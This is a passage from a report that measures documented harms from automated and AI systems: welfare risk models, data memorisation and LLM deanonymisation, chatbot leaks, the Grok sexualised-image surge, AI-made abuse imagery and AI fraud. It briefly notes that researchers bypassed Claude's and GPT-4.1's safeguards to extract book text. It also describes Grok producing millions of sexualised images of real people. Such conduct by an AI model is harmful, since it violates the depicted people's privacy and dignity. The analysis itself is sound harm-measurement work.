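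The Dutch tax authority used a risk model, trained on earlier cases, that scored each application and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. In a 2020 investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so a non-Dutch parent could come under suspicion partly because of nationality. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The discrimination is as well documented as any in this field, because the regulator that found it had access to the system.

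Officials and judges, not the model, decided what happened next. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, described an "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, under which a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove a payment of a few hundred euros might have to return the full €10,000. Officials also refused repayment plans to parents whom they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often on weak evidence. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading until October 2019. The committee concluded that parliament, ministers, officials and judges had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

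Not every case in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal began with a risk score. The best-known group of victims were clients of a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials suspected the agency of fraud and stopped its clients' benefits without examining each family's situation, so a fair risk model would not have protected them. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017, years before the public debate about the model.

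The inquiries do not establish how many victims the model selected, so nobody can calculate its share of the damage. The model affected which families suffered, while the law and the officials who applied it largely determined how badly. If the model had been neutral, the same law would still have led to ruinous demands, but for a different mix of families. Under a milder law, many parents flagged by the biased model would have faced an unfair check and a small bill.

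### Robodebt, a harm from simple arithmetic

The damage from Australia's Robodebt scheme came from an averaging calculation, not a risk model. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's yearly income in tax records with what they had told the welfare agency. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

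Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the yearly income of A$26,000 into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work, so the system treats the person as having hidden income and owing money. By law, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the debts had no legal basis unless the income was steady.

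Officials had used averaging before, but on a smaller scale and usually with more checking by staff. Automation let the agency send about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year, and recipients had to prove they owed nothing. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

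Robodebt's calculation, dividing by 26, is not AI on the usual definitions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is not meant to cover systems that merely carry out rules written by people. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists Robodebt. Whether to include it depends on the question. It doesn't help show whether machine learning brings new dangers, because a spreadsheet could have produced the same debts. But it is among the most useful cases for deciding how a government should check automated decisions, because the people who received the letters needed an official to look at their payslips, and would have needed one just as much if a neural network had calculated the debt.

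Robodebt also suggests that remedies focused on bias can miss other harms. The scheme applied the same averaging formula to everyone. An auditor could have compared the results for men and women or for different ethnic groups, found no large difference, and missed that the debts were unlawful.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Some welfare agencies now use machine learning to choose whom to check. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had tested its model for spotting fraud in applications for benefit advances, and found that it selected people unequally by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said staff still make the final decision. The test does not show how many honest claimants lost money or had to wait for it.

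Amsterdam tried to prevent such disparities before launching its own model, Smart Check. The city gave unusual access to *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, whose joint investigation from June 2025 is the fullest account of the attempt. Smart Check was meant to screen new welfare applications and select which to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

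The designers followed much of the advice from AI ethics researchers. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to a score. It used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and past benefit claims. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as factors like postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. The city paid for outside reviews and consulted a council that represents people on benefits. The council opposed the project because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects and doubted there was enough fraud to justify it.

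The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In testing, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, even though it was not given anyone's nationality. Other factors evidently carried some of the same information. The city had decided that fairness meant spreading wrongful investigations evenly, so the team gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data. This largely removed the gap on historical data.

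In 2023 the city tried the new version of Smart Check on real applications for three months. It flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias had also returned in a different direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports found in its own analysis that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not mentioned in its documents.

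One likely reason is that 3,400 cases leave few in each group once a team divides them by sex, nationality and family situation, so a correction that works on old files may not hold for new applicants. The files also cover only people whom caseworkers chose to investigate, so nobody knows how many problems the others would have had. Researchers who study defendants in jail face the same gap in their data.

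Amsterdam ended the Smart Check project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros, because the model was biased and offered too little benefit. If it had found many more real problems, the city might have faced a hard choice between effectiveness and equality. Caseworkers went back to selecting applications themselves, with whatever biases they had before.

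## What loss of privacy has been demonstrated?

People who lose privacy to an AI system are often not told, so the evidence rarely begins with a complaint. A model may repeat personal details from its training text or infer facts that a person never stated. The evidence for both comes mainly from laboratories. A company may also collect people's data without asking them, and strangers may get hold of what people told a chatbot. Regulators, journalists and security researchers have recorded real cases of both.

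### What models memorise

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it can also store particular passages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability because it was in the training text. Extraction is narrower because it also requires a prompt that gets the model to reproduce the passage.

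*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises the early studies that extracted training text from models. Carlini and colleagues recovered sensitive information from a model's training text. They later found that models memorise more if they are larger, if the training text repeats a passage, and if the prompt contains more of the original context. Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models, and in 2023 extracted some from ChatGPT despite its safeguards.

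The clearest recent figures on personal data come from small research models. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training documents and gave each model the text just before each one. The largest model, Pythia-6.9b, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. Someone who has the preceding text usually has the rest of the document too, so the test is better at showing what a model has stored than what a stranger could learn from it.

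Commercial models can store much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four of them in August and September 2025, and reported the results in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In single runs with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The study shows that safeguards did not reliably stop models from reproducing training text, but it did not test personal data. Repetition increases memorisation, so results for a novel quoted on thousands of web pages are a poor guide to whether a model would reproduce a phone number that appears on one.

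Some apparent extractions are only good guesses. Cooper and colleagues used a published technique to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same technique also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. They therefore compare passages from the training text with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. To judge a single passage, they calculate

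*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of unseen passages and *k* is how many of them the model finds at least as probable as the passage in question. If a passage beats all 99 unseen ones, *p* is 1/100. A tester who claims memorisation only at that level will be wrong about at most 1% of unseen passages on average.

The correction matters most for short strings. OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training text is public, correctly completed the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of passages it had not, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Email addresses are also short, and a model can often guess one from a person's name and employer, though the address's owner may not care whether the model memorized it or guessed it.

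### Guessing facts and identities

People reveal more in ordinary writing than they realise. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that details shared with a chatbot can reveal unexpected things when combined. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) had models and human volunteers guess 12 personal attributes of invented social media users from their posts and pictures. The best model was right 54.25% of the time and the volunteers 36.28%. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), research of this kind lacks real-world data.

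Identifying the person behind an anonymous account is a more serious threat, because it can expose everything they have written there. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on real people's writing. Their software summarised what a person had written, searched for likely candidates and either named one or gave no answer.

| Test | People sought | Correctly identified | Share of answers that were right |
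|---|---|---|---|
| Naming users of the technology forum Hacker News, with web access | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Naming scientists from interview transcripts, with web access | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Matching LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Matching Reddit users' film comments in different communities | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |
| Matching Reddit users' older and newer comments | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |

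An adapted version of the best-known older method found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at the same 99% standard. Lermen and colleagues write that their software relies on the same clues as a skilled investigator, but each search of the open web cost $1 to $4. Online anonymity has depended partly on nobody being willing to spend hours unmasking an ordinary person, and this protection is much weaker if software can do the work for a few dollars.

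The success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. Someone who publishes such a link has no reason to be careful about other clues. In the film test, users who revealed more were easier to match. When 90% of the matches had to be correct, the researchers could match 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

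The 99% figure for LinkedIn also depends on all 987 people having a Hacker News account. Suppose someone searches for 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 have an account. At the rate in the test, the software would find about 450 of the 1,000. It named the wrong account for roughly 0.46% of people in the test, and if it did the same for the 99,000 without an account, it would link about another 450 people to a stranger's posts. About half of its answers would be wrong. As in the welfare office example, a small error rate produces many false positives when the base rate is low. Someone wrongly linked to an anonymous account may suffer as much as someone correctly identified.

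These are laboratory demonstrations, and the researchers avoided testing truly anonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit. The closest case to a recorded loss of privacy involves scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The software apparently identified nine of them, but the researchers checked these matches by hand and could not fully confirm them.

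### Collection without consent

Clearview AI, a US company, copies pictures of faces from public web pages and stores them in a database. A client can submit a photograph and search for others of the same person, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Wrong matches can harm people, as the American arrests show, but privacy regulators would object even if every match were right, because the people in the database did not agree to be there.

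The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal overturned both in 2023, finding that the company's activities fell outside UK data protection law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview has since obtained permission to appeal.

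Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI €20 million. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that an Italian official was still working with US authorities to notify Clearview of the penalty. The consultancy URM writes in *ICO’s Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* that fines against companies without UK assets are practically unenforceable. The size of a fine therefore reflects how seriously a regulator took the violation, and may have little to do with what the company pays.

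Clearview's collection of faces is documented, since the collected faces are its product. The remaining disputes are about which law applies and what the penalty should be. Regulators can act without finding anyone who lost a job or was stalked because of the database, so the fines are not evidence that this happened.

Companies that train language models also copy web pages without asking the people named in them. Subramani and colleagues write that these collections contain millions of pieces of personal information. In *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the law firm Ashfords treats the Clearview litigation as important for how AI companies may use personal data in training. But the higher tribunal was considering a service that identifies and monitors people. Training a language model on someone's old blog is a quite different use of the data, so a final defeat for Clearview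 would not make all such training unlawful.

### Conversations that reached strangers

Most chatbots have a "share" button that creates a web page with a copy of the conversation. Many people who used it to send a chat to a friend or colleague did not realise that search engines might find the page. In 2025 a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that had become searchable in this way. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that they included alleged non-disclosure agreements and discussions of relationships. Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, some containing medical questions and passwords, according to a *Forbes* count cited in eWeek's *Grok AI's Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google*.

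These figures count conversations, and one user may have shared dozens. Adding the figures to each other or to later finds would count some conversations twice. For example, 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports on conversations in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, and some of them may also have appeared on Google.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI ended the option that made chats searchable and admitted that the option had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". A similar problem affected Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that the conversations on Google included names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that users choose whether to share a chat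 and that it does not give search engines a list of the links. The search that had revealed the chats soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that searches still turned up documents and small apps that people had made with Claude. Nobody has published a total for the exposed material.

Anthropic is right that users pressed the share button themselves, but a person who sends a link to one colleague has not agreed to make the conversation public. The same misunderstanding has affected users of several companies' products.

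Leaks can also happen when users have shared nothing. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files open on the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) also mentions business documents. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone with bad intentions had opened the files.

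A user may not know which company holds their data. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed a breach, its second, that exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking program (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

The security firm Dragos designed a test to catch such thefts. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts to AI services and hid a different set of fake secrets in each. If anyone tried to use a secret, Dragos knew that someone had read that prompt. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the test uncovered breaches at three providers. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, none of the three knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every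 test prompt that Dragos sent to one provider during several short periods in late October. They presumably took real customers' prompts too, but nobody has said how many.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing them. Dragos reports that a Chinese AI laboratory opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts it received with this or a similar setting. In one case, people in Beijing and Shanghai opened a link 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, so somebody had kept a copy. Dragos sells security products, and its findings are hard for outsiders to check because it has not named the companies. The method is sound, though, because each secret existed in only one prompt.

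Companies may also let their own workers read conversations. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people read some ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive information.

Courts can force disclosure on a larger scale. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it over copyright. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and only the parties' lawyers and experts may see the material, so users face far less risk than they would from a public leak of the same size. But the interviews with scientists had also been redacted, and software could still identify some of the speakers.

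### Why nobody can count the victims

For leaked conversations, researchers often have counts of the exposed files and chats but hardly any information about what happened to the people in them. Most other harms in this report have some known victims but no figure for how many people were exposed.

One reason is that victims do not know they have lost privacy. If three AI providers failed to notice thefts from their own systems, their customers had little chance of noticing. Someone whose face is in Clearview's database gets no message when a client's search matches it.

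The damage may also come much later and from an unknown source. A thief can sell a stolen password to someone who tries it a year later, and a photograph posted long ago can be used to make a sexual deepfake. A person turned down for a job because an employer read an old chat about depression will probably never learn the reason. Even people who discover a fraud often cannot trace it to one leak, because several companies may have lost the same details.

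Incident databases do not fill this gap. Atherton placed 12 of the 148 incidents from the summer of 2026 in a group that covers privacy, identity and reputation. He describes the group as fake pictures of events, unauthorised use of people's faces or voices, and similar deception, and does not mention leaked data. Some data leaks appear under other headings, such as a case in which an AI agent at Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees. The group's total is therefore mostly a count of incidents other than privacy losses.

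### Is losing control of data an injury?

Courts disagree about who counts as a victim, so even perfect information would not settle the number of victims. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The agency had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the false label on the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. By five votes to four, the court held that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm and could seek damages in federal court.

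In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in secret. A lower court had accepted that people could be compensated for loss of control over their data alone. The Supreme Court ruled instead that, under the data protection law in force at the time, each person had to show financial damage or distress.

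Unknown people collected the details of hundreds of millions of Facebook users and published them online. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a user could claim compensation for losing control of their data, without having to prove misuse or fear, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate.

Those who want proof of further damage argue that courts exist to repair injuries, and that a person who has lost no money, sleep or reputation has nothing to repair. They also worry that with compensation of €100 per person, a leak of a million people's details would cost a company €100 million even if nobody ever looked at the file. They argue that regulators can punish careless companies without treating every customer as injured.

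The opposing argument is that misuse is hard to trace because the thief holds the evidence, so companies that lose data will seldom pay if victims must prove what was done with it. Disclosure also cannot be undone. A person whose medical questions are public can no longer decide who knows about them, even if no employer has read them yet. The dissenting justices in *TransUnion* added that the law had given each person a right to an accurate file, and that violating an individual's right had long been enough to bring a case.

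The argument about proof is strong where strangers have obtained the data, as in the thefts Dragos detected, but weaker for an open folder that perhaps only a security researcher found. A rule that compensated people only after outsiders had obtained their data would cover the Facebook users but not necessarily everyone in the 302.ai files. Clearview is harder to place because it took the pictures from public pages but made it possible to find all of a person's pictures from a single photograph.

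## How much damage do deepfakes, fraud and other misuse do?

Criminals and abusers use AI to fake sexual images of real people, imitate voices and break into computers. Bengio and colleagues found that the criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented but poorly measured, and that most of the evidence comes from incident databases. Surveys, helplines and police complaints give better figures for some kinds of misuse, but several of the best-known totals count pictures or forms instead of people. These crimes are also older than generative AI, so some of the damage would have happened without it.

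### Victims of sexual deepfakes

In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, or about 350 people, said that someone had made fake intimate images of them without their consent. If just 1% of respondents had said yes carelessly or as a joke, nearly half of the reported cases would be false. The opposite error is at least as likely, because people can't report images they don't know about. The survey also dates from 2023, when the tools were worse and harder to find, so the true share is probably higher now.

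Other survey figures measure how many people have seen deepfakes. Fifteen per cent of UK adults said they had seen a pornographic one, but this doesn't show how many people have been depicted in them, because millions can watch a fake of one film star.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, reported in 2024 that 15% of American high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. This figure doesn't measure how many students were victims, because hundreds of students at one school may have heard about the same picture. The charity Thorn asked young people about their own experience. In its 2025 report on about 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, roughly one in 17 said they had been the victim of a sexual deepfake. That question comes much closer to measuring prevalence, although the sample was small and Thorn also develops child-safety software.

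Before AI, faking a nude picture took skill and time that few people would spend on a classmate. A "nudify" app needs only an ordinary photograph and a few seconds. As a result, people who never took or sent an intimate picture can now be victims, and children can be offenders.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. Requests surged on 31 December after Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X and makes Grok, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

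The *New York Times* journalists ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, estimated 65%, or about three million, from a random sample of 20,000 images. It also counted men and children, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the more than 20,000 images it covers showed people in "minimal attire". The estimates differ about as much as one would expect from their definitions, and it is well established that Grok posted millions of sexualised images.

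The figure for children is rougher. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338, according to The Decoder. Chance alone could put that estimate anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging a person's age from an altered picture adds more error. AI Forensics' figure of 2% is four times as high, but it covers everyone whom Google's Gemini model judged to be 18 or younger, so it includes some adults and possibly some pictures that were not sexual. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

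Nobody has counted the victims. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, and did not determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users presumably altered pictures of themselves or of invented people, and one woman may appear in hundreds of images. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual image a minute on 31 December in the stream it observed, Indicator reports, whereas CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it covered only the first day of the surge.

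Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers whom Conger and colleagues cite. Users had to seek out that older site, but Grok put the same kind of tool inside a large social network, where the woman in the picture and everyone who knew her might see the result. Some women replied to the posts to demand their removal.

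X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and later said it would block requests to show real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not at first cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The surge on X is among the best-measured cases of image abuse because the pictures were public. Outsiders may be unable to measure similar abuse in private apps.

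### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. UK law treats an AI-made image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. The IWF's figures for 2025 give very different impressions depending on what one counts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse material | 193 | 491 | – |
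| AI-made images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Children's own reports that include an image they believe is faked | – | 397 | 420 |

Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose by 154% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of images and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. So the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands.

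The number of still images then rose sharply. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, already more than the 4,512 she gives for all of 2025. (The charity's own figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 4,586.) The totals vary partly because one report can lead analysts to a large collection. There were about 36 images or videos per report in 2024 and about 16 in 2025.

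The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025 were AI-made. The real share may be higher, because analysts may mistake some AI images for photographs. They used to recognise many by their glossy, over-polished look, but by 2025 some were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs.

The most severe legal category made up 23% of the AI-made images and 15% of the others, which supports the charity's view, reported by Desmarais (2026), that AI content is more extreme than older material. But the least severe category was also larger among AI images, at 64% against 50%.

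Many of these images harm real children. Offenders train models on photographs of abuse victims and make new pictures of them, so a person can be victimized again years after the abuse ended. The charity warns that its figures do not show how many children are affected, because creators sometimes make large sets of images of the same child.

The Internet Watch Foundation's helpline for under-18s, Report Remove, comes closer to counting victims, since each report comes from a young person in the UK about pictures of themselves. The charity's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the imagery was illegal in 268 of them. That does not confirm that AI made it, because "faked" is what the child believes and includes other kinds of editing. The charity only began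 asking whether imagery was faked in 2025, so some of the rise in reports may come from more children knowing that such fakes exist. But many frightened children probably never contact a helpline.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) reports in *Generative AI (GAI)* that more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse material were identified in 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum, since it counts only identified children. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. NCMEC also describes cases in which a child refused to send a stranger a nude picture, so the stranger made one with AI and used it for blackmail. Sexual blackmail of children is an older crime, but refusing to send a picture used to be a better defence against it.

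### The million reports that came from Amazon

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies report suspected child abuse material. Reports with an AI label rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These figures are not a reliable count of AI-made images, because companies could tick the box marked "Generative AI" for quite different reasons.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains the mistake in a letter to the organisation (Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Amazon had scanned its AI training data for known abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, with those in a database. It ticked the AI box when it reported the matches, although it said none of the material was AI-generated. It had also set a loose threshold for a match, so many of the files were probably not abuse material.

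In the first half of 2025, 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-labelled reports came from Amazon. The *New York Times* described a flood of AI-made abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg investigated. NCMEC now breaks down the 2025 total:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
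| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but its role unclear | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | over 3,000 |

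Only the 7,000 reports in the second-to-last row, about 0.5 per cent of the total, clearly concern finished AI-made material. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there never was a massive increase in AI-made abuse material and that there were very few reports of it.

She was right about the headline, but her conclusion goes a little too far. Excluding Amazon's, there were still about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, roughly six times the total for 2024. Companies may have looked harder, and uploading an old abuse image to a chatbot is different from creating a new one, but both are misuse. Companies also leave much AI-generated material unlabeled. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies that reported them had labeled only about 11,000 that way.

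### How a fraud comes to count as AI fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public and adds up the losses. Its report on 2025 was the first to give a total for AI. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

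The AI total counts complaints that reported "AI-related information", according to ASIS International, a professional body for security staff, so it depends on what victims write. A mother who sends money to a cloned voice and then reaches her real son may well mention AI, but someone fooled by a fluent email has no way of knowing whether a chatbot wrote it. The FBI has said that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The total could also include fraud that didn't use AI, because victims may mistake an ordinary impostor for a deepfake, or mention AI because a fake investment scheme promised profits from "AI trading".

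Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams make up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-labelled losses, but only 41% of all losses, based on IC3's figure of $8.6 billion for investment fraud. These scams involve large losses with or without AI, so a group of complaints that contains more of them will have a higher average. The difference in averages therefore does not mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal.

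Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, or by about $4.3 billion. Even if all the AI-labelled losses were new and none of those frauds would have worked without AI, those losses would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The rest came from older methods or from AI that nobody noticed, and the complaints don't show how much came from each.

Other US agencies do not report how much money is lost to fraud that uses AI. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, warned in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023. Criminals were using fake identity documents, for instance, to get past banks' checks on new customers. The agency asked banks to add a code to such reports so that it could find them, but it gave no total for losses. Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the Federal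 Trade Commission for 2024. The commission sorts these reports by type of scam, contact method and payment method, but not by whether the fraudster used AI.

Companies that sell advice or protection often use much larger numbers. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure can't be for AI fraud alone, though people sometimes quote both figures that way, because it nearly equals the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year. At a steady growth rate, losses would have reached about $22 billion in 2025. The FBI's actual total was close to this, but only 4% of it was labelled as AI-related. The growth Deloitte forecast may therefore happen even if generative AI isn't what causes it.

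### A video call in Hong Kong

One of the best-documented AI frauds hit the British engineering firm Arup. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). Hong Kong police described the case in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

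Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from publicly available footage, and that the people on the screen gave instructions without really conversing with the employee. The AI-generated video dispelled the employee's doubts about the first message. The scheme was otherwise mostly an old one, in which fraudsters pose as executives who need an urgent and confidential payment. The FBI classes such schemes as business email compromise, a category that accounted for $3 billion of losses in 2025.

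In a laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time, which suggests that this kind of impersonation can fool many people. Seeing or hearing a familiar person used to be a sensible way to check a strange request, and a convincing fake defeats that check. A bank can still stop the fraud by phoning the real executive on a known number before releasing a large sum.

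### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were actively using general-purpose AI by early 2026. They also mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The competition demonstrated an ability that defenders can also use, and Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

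The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the agency, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

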